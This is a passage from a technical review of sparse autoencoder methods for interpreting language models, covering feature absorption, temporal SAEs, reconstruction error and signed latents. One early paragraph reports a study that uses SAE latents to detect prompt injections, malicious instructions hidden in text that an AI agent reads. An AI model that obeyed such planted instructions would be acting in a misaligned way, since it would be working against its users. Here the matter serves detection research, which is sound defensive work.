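The paper's own method, the Persistent SAE, learns a separate $\lambda$ for each latent while it trains the dictionary. This kept the variance explained at 0.73. The slowest 1% of latents gave an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.52 for a random 1% of ordinary latents, so the method mainly concentrates the subject information in fewer latents. With all its latents, the Persistent SAE reached an AUC of 0.83, below that of the simple average.

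In a case study, Luo and colleagues looked for prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs gave the clearest signal at the end of the suspicious passage, but slow latents retained more of it up to 350 tokens later. Memory in the latents can't explain this by itself. One of the slow latents listed in the study has a $\lambda$ of 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens and would be negligible after 350. The same latents must have fired again later, as Luo and colleagues suggest, because the model's own vectors still contained something about the injection.

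### Keeping the encoder on one token

If a model's vector already contains its context, an SAE might need only a training objective that separates features that change slowly across tokens from those that change quickly. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept an encoder that takes a single vector as input and changed the loss. They reserved 20% of the latents for high-level features and trained these latents to have more similar values on neighbouring tokens than on tokens from different texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the latents could satisfy the objective by never changing.

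With this change, the SAE explained 75% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, against 76% for BatchTopK, and the interpretability scores were equal. Probes on the latents were considerably better at identifying a token's subject and the passage it came from. The encoder still uses one token at a time, so this improvement could not have come from giving it more context.

The choice of neighbours determines which features the method favours. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one, probe accuracy rose by 0.11 for the source passage but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. The high-level latents also may not always change more slowly than the rest. They changed more smoothly in Bhalla and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, but Luo and colleagues found the opposite with their own version of the method on the same model.

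In a June 2026 note from Anthropic, Der, Kamath and Thompson took averaging further by averaging the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, an assistant claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the question, so this latent is plausibly relational.

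A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the latents alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones. Averaging helps identify what dominates a turn but loses the individual words that stand out in it.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

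Ordinary SAEs also contain latents that seem to follow the dominant topic without any change to the method. These are the context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found among the dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. They noticed that some dense latents stay active over long runs of tokens, and that within an antipodal pair the active latent often switches when the topic changes. What each latent responds to differs between texts:

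| Pair | Text | One latent | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, 7541 and 2009 | A | Facts about a casino | The search for a buyer |
| Layer 12, 7541 and 2009 | B | Healthcare | A press conference |
| Layer 13, 15275 and 11449 | C | Children's mental health | Mentions of the podcast |
| Layer 13, 15275 and 11449 | D | A restaurant chain's promotions | Financial measures |

To test whether these directions affect the output, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a text and let it continue, with and without steering. To steer, they removed the pair's directions from the last token's vector and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to the phrases that had activated one latent or to those that had activated its opposite, or marked it as unclear.

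A flip is a case where steering changed the judgement, and a correct flip is one in the intended direction. For the pair 15275 and 11449, 81.5% of flips were correct. If steering had no effect, flips should go either way equally often, and a pair with 40 flips would reach 75% correct only about one time in 1,000. Several pairs passed 75%, so the effect is unlikely to be chance.

The judge also compared the continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Sun and colleagues suggest that each pair acts as a register, a place where the model records which of the topics in the current text is active. The direction would then have no fixed topic.

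The rise in unclear judgements is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A continuation about a casino buyer will seldom resemble phrases about healthcare or a press conference, whatever the latents represent. If 7541 always marked background facts and 2009 always marked current events, that would fit texts A and B in the table, but a judge comparing subject matter would still answer "unclear". The descriptions a language model wrote for 7541 are ambiguous in the same way. Those based on examples from one text are specific, such as a particular series of books, while those based on several texts are as vague as "lists or enumerations of related items". A vague description could mean that the latent has no fixed meaning, or that it has an abstract meaning the language model failed to identify. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general property that is hard to interpret.

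On either interpretation, the latents are probably relational, because a passage is background or the active topic only in relation to the rest of its text. They are also evidence against the strongest reading of *Priors in Time*, since an SAE whose prior ignores order still learned latents that stay active through whole passages. However, the SAE did not provide a label that holds from one text to the next.

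A further intervention could help distinguish a register from a general property. Suppose the model marks each token with $+1$ or $-1$ along one direction $g$, according to which of two topics it belongs to, and uses attention to retrieve content from tokens with the same mark. For marks $a_t$ and $a_s$ at two tokens, the contribution to attention is

$$(a_t\,g)\cdot(a_s\,g)=a_t\,a_s$$

when $g$ has length 1. Reversing the mark on the last token alone changes which earlier tokens match it, which fits the steering results. Reversing every mark in the text leaves all the products the same, so the continuation should keep its original topic. If the direction instead represents a general property, such as background against current event, reversing it everywhere should still change the continuation.

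## Where a missed feature could go: other latents or the reconstruction error

If an SAE has no latent for a comparison that the model represents, it has either spread the comparison over other latents or left it in the reconstruction error, mixed with everything else it fails to reconstruct. In the first case, the error contains no trace of the comparison.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is the best-documented way for one latent to take over another's direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrated it in a toy model with four features in perpendicular directions, each with a value of 1 when active. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty learned a clean latent for each.

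Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rarer features, the child, active only when the common one, the parent, was active. The parent's latent then did not activate whenever the child was active, and the child's latent added both directions to the reconstruction. The other two features still had clean latents.

This arrangement lowers the penalty without adding any error. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and the child. Suppose the child's latent adds $c+\delta p$, and the parent's latent has the value $1-\delta$ when both features are present. The reconstruction is then correct for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

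$$(1-\delta)\,p+(c+\delta p)=p+c.$$

Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. When every decoder direction has length 1, the two latent values add up to $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. Full absorption also reduces the number of active latents from two to one. This explains why Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty but can use the freed slot for another latent.

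They found a clear example in a published SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it is about five times as active as the S latent, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

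To check whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma for the word's first letter and compared its score for S with its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the latent encodes the first letter as well as the word.

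Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and some of their own for small Llama and Qwen models, with both L1 and TopK sparsity. They counted a token as absorbed if the probe identified its first letter correctly, the main latents for that letter did not activate, and one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

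The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the direction. The metric also works only up to layer 17, because attention has moved the information about the letter to another token by then. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that replaces the ablation with each latent's contribution to the probe's direction. This removes the limit on layers, but the test is still about spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026) evaluates a newer architecture on the same first-letter task.

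These results show that a larger dictionary does not reliably fix absorption. Leask and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of the best single latent depended on dictionary size in a complicated way that differed between datasets. But a word's first letter is an absolute feature, so the first-letter results do not show that absorption affects relational features more.

### When a comparison can be a parent

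A latent for a child feature can fully absorb the parent feature only if the parent is present whenever the child is. If the word "short" could occur without starting with S, its latent would sometimes add the "starts with S" feature when it was absent, and the reconstruction error would rise.

Some relations imply more general ones. "This is the larger price" implies "this is the larger one", so a latent for larger prices could absorb the general relation. The general latent would then fire on larger ages and distances but not on larger prices. A latent for the repetition of a particular word could absorb a general latent for repetition in the same way.

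A property of one item rarely implies the result of a comparison, because the other item can vary, but extreme values come close. For example, 95 is larger than 95.5% of the other two-digit numbers. In another toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the SAE absorbed part of the parent's direction even though the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The value of the parent's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was present.

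A latent for "larger" might therefore be weakest on numbers such as 95 and 99, where the comparison is easiest. Shrinkage and thresholds instead remove the latent's activation on near-ties. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by plotting the activation against both the number and its difference from the number it is compared with.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which specific features collapse into the direction they share. Suppose $k$ related features are active at once, and each has a component of size $\alpha$ outside the shared direction. Under an L0 penalty with weight $\lambda$, separate latents add $k\lambda$ to the loss and leave no error. A single shared latent adds $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is therefore better when

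$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With three active comparisons, such as longer, heavier and more expensive, and $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Above this threshold, the SAE would keep a general latent for "greater", and the information about which quantities were greater would be lost to the reconstruction error.

### Folding a difference into its two quantities

Two quantities together can determine a comparison even if neither does alone. The calculation below extends the idea of absorption to this case. It is an illustration, not a result from Chanin and colleagues or any other published study.

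Suppose a model stores two non-negative quantities, $a$ and $b$, along perpendicular unit directions $u$ and $w$, and writes their difference along a third perpendicular direction $v$. The activation is

$$h=a\,u+b\,w+(a-b)\,v=a(u+v)+b(w-v).$$

The activation $au+bw+(a-b)v$ equals $a(u+v)+b(w-v)$, so two latents with decoder directions $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(w-v)/\sqrt2$ can reconstruct it perfectly. Their values are $\sqrt2\,a$ and $\sqrt2\,b$, so one appears to represent only $a$ and the other only $b$. No latent represents the difference $a-b$ on its own, but the reconstruction error is still zero.

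Alternatively, the autoencoder can keep latents for $a$ and $b$ and add an antipodal pair for their difference. The latent values then sum to $a+b+|a-b|$, compared with $\sqrt2(a+b)$ for the folded version, so folding has the lower L1 penalty when one quantity is more than about 2.4 times the other.

| Quantities | Separate latents for $a$, $b$ and the difference | Two folded latents | Folded latents plus one for "both" |
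|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=0$ | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $a=0$, $b=1$ | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $a=b=1$ | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Which dictionary has the lower average penalty depends on the data. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is either 0 or 1, folding into two latents gives a lower penalty than separate latents as long as each quantity is present on less than about 59% of inputs. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, separate latents are slightly better, with an average penalty of 1.33 against 1.41. The separate version never has the lower L0 penalty. It needs three active latents whenever $a$ and $b$ are both positive and unequal, while the folded version needs two.

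As the last column shows, when both quantities are present and equal, the activation is $u+w$, and a third latent can represent it directly. The latent along $u+v$ then fires only when $a$ is present without $b$. With values of 0 and 1, this is exactly when $a$ is larger. A dictionary with enough latents could therefore still recover the comparison, though a researcher might label the latent "A without B" and not recognise it as a comparison.

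In the version with two latents, the encoder can compute the latent for $a$ from $u$ alone, but the latent's decoder adds equal amounts of $u$ and $v$. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such mismatches between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but note that they can have other causes. Steering would provide another clue, because increasing the latent for $a$ would also push the model towards treating $a$ as larger.

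A variable that records only which of two quantities is larger cannot be folded exactly into the two latents and the decoder bias. Suppose $s$ is $+1$ when $a>b$ and $-1$ when $a<b$. Exact folding would require $s=\alpha a+\beta b+\gamma$ for fixed numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Since $s=1$ when $(a,b)$ is $(2,1)$, $(3,1)$ or $(3,2)$, we must have $\alpha=\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$. The formula then gives $1$ for $(1,2)$, where $s$ is $-1$.

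An SAE could still represent part of $s$ through the latents for $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best linear approximation to $s$ is $2(a-b)$, which explains two-thirds of its variance. Separate latents must represent the remaining third, or it becomes reconstruction error.

### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

Some reconstruction error seems to persist however many latents an SAE has. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised squared error of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4, with $n$ latents of which $k$ can be active:

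$$L(n,k)=\exp(\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n)+\exp(\zeta+\eta\ln k).$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second depends only on $k$. With the fitted values $\zeta=-1.32$ and $\eta=-0.085$, the second term is about 0.20 for $k=32$ and 0.18 for $k=128$. If the formula held at every size, an SAE with 32 active latents could never explain more than about 80% of the variance. At 16 million latents, the first term is about 0.10, so the second term would make up two-thirds of the remaining error.

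Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term in the error, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any activation. They guess that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured may be pure noise. When they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, the error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 Small. Halving the error would therefore take about 34 million times as many latents for the Gaussian data, but about 14 times as many for GPT-2 Small. The error from a noise component would look constant over any range of sizes that researchers could train.

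*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) paraphrases this as a guess about components with "denser structure". Gao and colleagues tested only noise in their experiment, although the paraphrase makes dense comparisons sound like an obvious candidate.

### Linear and nonlinear error

By "dark matter", Engels and colleagues mean the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to predict each error vector from the activation that produced it. If $e(x)=x-\hat x$ is the error, they fitted a matrix $B$ and split the error into

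$$e(x)=\underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{e(x)-Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The linear part typically explained about half of the variance of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of its variance. The same tokens tended to be difficult for both small and large SAEs.

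In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. The extra latents mostly reduced the linear part of the error. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew. It also fell when more latents could be active.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, for which the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. Its latents were also about five percentage points more interpretable, according to an automated test. These differences support the idea that linear error contains more features the original SAE had not yet learned, but they are modest and come from a single original SAE.

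Nonlinear error still affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

To explain the results, they suppose that an activation consists of sparse features and a dense remainder. The SAE's error then has three sources: features without a latent, the dense remainder, and mistakes in how the SAE represents the features it has learned. They suggest that the first two mostly produce linear error and that the third produces nonlinear error. Simulations with artificial noise supported this when the data resembled SAE reconstructions, but not when the data were sums of random vectors.

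### Why the error does not identify its cause

If an SAE has no latent for a comparison along its own direction $v$, the error contains $(v\cdot x)v$. This is a linear function of the activation, even if the model computed the comparison nonlinearly. The split into linear and nonlinear error therefore does not directly support the inference that persistent error consists of relational features that SAEs cannot represent.

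The next table applies the split to examples from earlier sections. The percentages are calculations that assume each variable has its own directions and is independent of everything else.

| Cause of the error | Share of the error that is linear |
|---|---|
| No latent for a comparison | 100% |
| No latent for a rare topic | 100% |
| L1 subtracts 0.2 from a difference between $-1$ and $1$ | 84% |
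| A threshold sets differences smaller than 0.2 to zero | 0.8% |
| Ten latents tile a circle, with one active at a time | 3% |

In the reconstruction error, a missing comparison looks the same as a missing topic, but a comparison that the SAE represents and cuts off near zero looks more like a circular feature. The Gemma SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied use thresholds, so losing comparisons between nearly equal values could contribute to their nonlinear error, but we can't tell how much from the total.

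A simple comparison such as "larger" is also a poor match for the dense remainder, which Engels and colleagues define as something that does not fit in a low-dimensional subspace. The comparison may need only one direction, and Sun and colleagues' dense latents suggest that SAEs often learn such directions. Relations that involve many combinations, such as who owns which object, are better candidates for the dense remainder.

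Evidence from medical text suggests that the missing features are topics instead. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and explanations. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on general text, and less of their remaining error was linear. They had latents for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, among others. Much of the general SAEs' linear error on medical text therefore probably came from absolute features too rare in general text for those SAEs to learn.

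The encoder may also cause some of the error. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue that each SAE architecture favours concepts organised in a particular way, so a different encoder could miss different things. Engels and colleagues tested the encoder's role partly by keeping the dictionary and choosing the active latents for each input with a stronger search procedure. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. This suggests that poor selection of latents is not the main cause of nonlinear error, although the original encoder had already shaped the dictionary during training.

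Engels and colleagues also excluded the first 200 tokens of every text to avoid effects of position, since SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This was sensible for their purpose, but it makes the study less informative about position, one of the best-known relational variables.

### Looking for a named relation

The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to what it contains. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An SAE could explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. Such a reconstruction could leave out a comparison entirely without noticeably changing the usual explained-variance score.

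Ma, Mei and Sala found a related problem when they tested six SAEs for Gemma 3 1B on copying, subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification, which all depend on relations between words. The share of variance that an SAE left unexplained on a prompt had almost no correlation with how well the effects of single latents predicted their combined effect, so a better reconstruction did not mean that the latents explained the behaviour more simply.

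A direct test would be to train a probe for a known comparison on the SAE's error, but no published study appears to have done this. Indirect object identification provides some of the closest evidence. In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". The answer depends on which name appears twice.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study in which Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small's known mechanism for this task to build a dictionary by hand. For each value of each relevant property, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average activation for that value. Reconstructions from this dictionary preserved the model's behaviour. SAEs trained on prompts for the task did nearly as well, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test.

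The general SAEs therefore probably left information useful for the task in their reconstruction error. But the task-specific SAEs also used sparse, linear dictionaries, so their success suggests that the training data mattered more than the relational nature of the task. The general SAEs were also tuned less, which may explain part of the difference.

In another study of the same task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), information about whether GPT-2 Small would make a mistake was spread over many SAE latents rather than lost. A classifier that used all the latents predicted the mistakes with an AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.929 for the residual stream. The best single latent reached 0.839, and the top 50 together reached 0.920. This is only indirect evidence about the relation, because whether the model will make a mistake is a different variable from which name appears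 twice.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines angular reconstruction error, which is the error in an estimated direction and is unrelated to the SAE's own reconstruction error. This variable is plausibly relational, since it compares an estimate with the truth. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted it with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests. It is unclear whether the information was spread across several latents or lost to the SAE's reconstruction error.

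The error vector can contain useful information about a model's behaviour. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the error of a TopK SAE helped predict when an image classifier would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.726. The error from principal component analysis predicted this better, with an AUC of 0.766, although the SAE's reconstruction was slightly more accurate. The study's explanation is that an SAE uses different latents for different images, so its errors do not stay in a fixed subspace. A simple classifier could therefore miss a relation present in the error.

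If researchers already know the direction of a comparison, they can avoid this difficulty. For any direction $v$, the activation's component along it splits exactly into contributions from the decoder bias, each latent and the error:

$$v\cdot x=v\cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,(v\cdot d_i)+v\cdot e(x),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. In the folding example, the two latents contribute $a$ and $-b$, and the error contributes nothing. If the SAE had omitted the difference, the whole of $a-b$ would appear in the last term.

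Researchers could start with the direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that encodes which of two numbers is larger, because changing it is known to change the model's answer. They could measure how much of its variation comes from each latent and how much from the reconstruction error. They could then swap only the error vectors between a prompt where the first number is larger and one where the second is. If the swap changed the answer, the SAE would have left out information about the comparison that the model uses.

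To look for relations without a known direction, researchers could train a second SAE on the reconstruction error of the first. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses this approach to find features of specialised domains that a general SAE has missed. A second SAE trained this way on text full of comparisons might find missing relations, but it would also find missing topics. Prompts that contain the same items in different relations would help distinguish the relations from the topics.

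## What happens when the method is changed

If the sparsity prior hides relational features, an SAE that drops part of the prior should reveal more of them. Researchers have relaxed several assumptions of the standard method, usually to improve reconstruction or make latents easier to interpret, but they have tested very few relational variables in language models. Temporal Feature Analysis is an exception. Its dense part recovered the layout of a grid from a sequence of random words. The other results are more informative about why SAEs behave as they do than about comparisons.

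### One latent for both directions

A standard SAE needs an antipodal pair of latents to represent a signed variable because its latents cannot be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each solve an optimisation problem, finding the sparse code closest to the encoder's output under the condition that no value is negative. Dropping this condition from the TopK problem gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, along with their signs. If the encoder's output is 0.9, −0.8 and 0.3 and $k=2$, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −0.8.

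If latents can be negative, a difference $d$ between $-1$ and $1$ needs only one latent instead of two. This saves space in the dictionary but does not weaken the preference for zeros, because the L1 and L0 penalties treat $d$ and $-d$ alike. In the earlier L1 example, a signed latent would still be zero on near-ties, but it would lower the loss by as much as a pair of non-negative latents. An SAE that is short of latents would therefore be more likely to represent the comparison, although it would still represent the rare feature first.

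Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on four language models and tested them on two layers of each.

| Test | What a high score indicates | AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B | Layers where AbsTopK was best, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablating a few latents removes a bias, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | 0.27, 0.20, 0.22 | 8 |
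| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablating the latents for one class affects only that class | 0.34, 0.29, 0.30 | 8 |
| RAVEL | Researchers can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone | 0.73, 0.70, 0.71 | 6 |
| Sparse probing | A few latents identify a labelled concept | 0.76, 0.71, 0.73 | 6 |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology and little else | 0.93, 0.88, 0.90 | 6 |
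| Absorption | First-letter latents have few gaps | 0.73, 0.76, 0.75 | 6 |

The two tests that AbsTopK won everywhere, SCR and TPP, are also the least trustworthy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tracked four SAEs' scores during training. SCR scores for the two BatchTopK SAEs fell at most settings. TPP scores rose when the test ablated up to ten latents, but fell for all four SAEs when it ablated 50 or more. If training improves an SAE, a score that falls during training is a poor measure of its quality.

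None of the six tests requires comparing two items. Zhu and colleagues' main example is a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", which contrasts two values of an absolute variable.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* adds a sign to the Gated SAE. Let $t_i$ be the activation's component along the decoder direction of latent $i$, after subtracting the decoder bias, and let $\pi_i=\alpha_i t_i+\beta_i$ be a score that decides whether the latent fires. In the simplest version, the latent's value is

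$$a_i=\begin{cases}\ \ \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i t_i+m_i) & \text{if } \pi_i>\theta_i\\ -\mathrm{ReLU}(-g_i t_i+m_i) & \text{if } \pi_i<-\theta_i\\ \ \ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty applies only to $\pi_i$, so it does not shrink the values of active latents. On artificial data with signed variables, this SAE reconstructed the inputs as well as a Gated SAE with twice as many latents. The values from another signed SAE, which subtracts a threshold as L1 does, needed to be about 25% larger, so allowing negative values did not remove the shrinkage. But each variable was active on only some inputs, so the test did not cover a comparison that has a value on every input.

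The researchers then trained SAEs on three kinds of activation from each of two language models. At an L0 of 64, a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents explained about as much variance as a Gated SAE with 32,768, with differences in $R^2$ between −0.008 and +0.022. However, many of the Gated SAE's latents never fired. On MLP outputs from Pythia-1B, 74% were dead, which left about 8,600 working latents, fewer than in the sign-aware SAE, where almost all latents worked. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that signs make a dictionary twice as efficient.

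A blinded audit tested whether the two sides of a signed latent had opposite meanings. Two language models described each side of 150 latents from example texts and then judged how the sides were related. They found a coherent opposition in two of the 135 latents on which they agreed. They judged the sides unrelated in 64% of cases, almost the same as the 65% for randomly paired sides. The rate was similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and for nearly opposite pairs from a Gated SAE (63%). The models correctly identified all four clear opposites included as a check.

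The two sides can be unrelated because features that rarely occur together can share a latent. If two equally strong features never occur together and their directions have cosine similarity $c\le 0$, a single signed direction loses at least $(1+c)/2$ of their energy. This minimum is zero for exact opposites and half for perpendicular features, and even losing half may be worthwhile when latents are scarce. The audit gives little reason to expect comparisons in signed latents or antipodal pairs, but it did not concentrate on dense latents, where Sun and colleagues found the clearest pairs.

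Interventions gave a different result. The researchers pushed each signed latent to its positive and negative extremes and correlated the resulting changes in the next-token log probabilities. The average score was 0.83, with the sign reversed so that 1 means exactly opposite effects. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, and opposing pairs from the Gated SAE scored between −0.38 and −0.71. Signed latents can therefore have opposite effects on the output even when their two sides have unrelated meanings, so steering a latent successfully in both directions would be weak evidence that it represents a comparison.

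These results separate the effect of non-negativity from that of sparsity. They support the idea that antipodal pairs arise because the latents are non-negative, but they do not test whether the sparsity penalty hides comparisons.

### A dense channel beside the dictionary

A more direct test is to exempt part of the activation from the sparsity constraint. In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, add a small linear bottleneck beside the SAE. The reconstruction has the form

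$$\hat x = UVx + W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $f$ is the sparse code, $V$ reduces the activation to $r$ numbers and $U$ maps them back. All $r$ numbers can be nonzero on every token without affecting the sparsity of the code.

The worked example shows why dense variables should end up in this channel. With an L0 penalty of 0.04 per active latent, the best sparse code leaves a total loss of about 0.035 for the comparison $d$ and 0.0004 for the rare feature of equal energy. Giving $d$ one of the $r$ dimensions removes its entire loss, including the error on near-ties, while the rare feature would gain almost nothing from one. Any dense variable would benefit as $d$ does, whether or not it represents a comparison.

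On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a bottleneck with $r=24$, about 1% of the model's dimensions, reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Sparse probing and TPP scores improved at the same sparsity. The high-frequency penalty of Smith and colleagues also removes dense latents, but the SAE must then represent their content with sparser latents, whereas the bottleneck can carry that content itself.

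Deng and colleagues call the component it absorbs a computational scaffold. It consists mostly of the directions of greatest variance and a few dimensions with unusually large values. Removing this scaffold raised the model's next-token cross-entropy by a factor of 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the top 24 principal components. This gap is puzzling because the two subspaces are nearly identical. Either the small difference between them matters a great deal, or the two removals did different kinds of damage.

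The size of the increase suggests that removing the scaffold did more than take information away from the model. Delisle and Tan measured a cross-entropy of 3.0 nats for the intact Gemma 2 2B. If Deng and colleagues started from a similar value, the edit raised it to about 22 nats. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give only about 12.5. The edited model must therefore have assigned high probability to wrong tokens, as one might expect if the edit pushed it into a state it never reaches on real text.

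A component may also have a large effect on predictions without containing anything specific to the text. Delisle and Tan fixed the coefficient of the top principal component, first at its overall average and then at its average for each token position.

| Model | Cross-entropy, unedited | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 |
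| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 |

In GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, the average for the position restored almost all of the lost performance. The token's index, the least relational kind of position, was therefore enough to predict what mattered about this component. The average restored about two-thirds of the loss in Qwen and only a quarter in Pythia-6.9B, so the component must contain something else in those models.

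The scaffold has 24 dimensions, and at least some of them seem to contain information about the text. Removing the scaffold lowered a classifier's accuracy at sorting MMLU questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while ablating 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topics hardly changed it. If the classifier was not retrained after the scaffold was removed, it could have failed because its inputs had moved outside their usual range. Even if the topic information was gone, the result would be about an absolute feature, not a relational one.

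The best reason to suspect that the scaffold has a relational part is that Sun and colleagues found context-binding latents at the same layer of the same model. Researchers could measure how much of these latents' decoder directions lies within the scaffold, then swap only that part between two texts. If the model continued with the other topic from its own text, the scaffold would contain a variable whose meaning depends on context.

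The evidence so far shows that the component is dense and that the model depends on it, which favours the view that dense latents reflect something real. It also gives some support to the idea that sparsity is poorly suited to dense variables, although the sparse dictionaries had not lost the component altogether. Ablating the 787 latents most closely aligned with the component raised cross-entropy by a factor of 2.9, and Deng and colleagues conclude that SAEs encode it redundantly. If the component does include comparisons, they would probably be spread over many latents.

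### Nested dictionaries

Other changes keep the code sparse but alter which sparse code has the lowest loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another. The first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for several values of $m$. Apart from a term that discourages dead latents, the loss is

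$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{m\in M}\Big\lVert x-b_{\mathrm{dec}}-\sum_{i\le m}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

For Gemma 2 2B, $M$ contained five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536.

This counteracts feature absorption. In the earlier example, the latent for a child feature took over a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, and the full reconstruction remained perfect. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When both features are present, the activation is $p+c$ and this dictionary reconstructs only $(1-\delta)p$. Its squared error is $1+\delta^2$, which is lowest without absorption ($\delta=0$), so training now favours a parent latent that fires even when the child is present.

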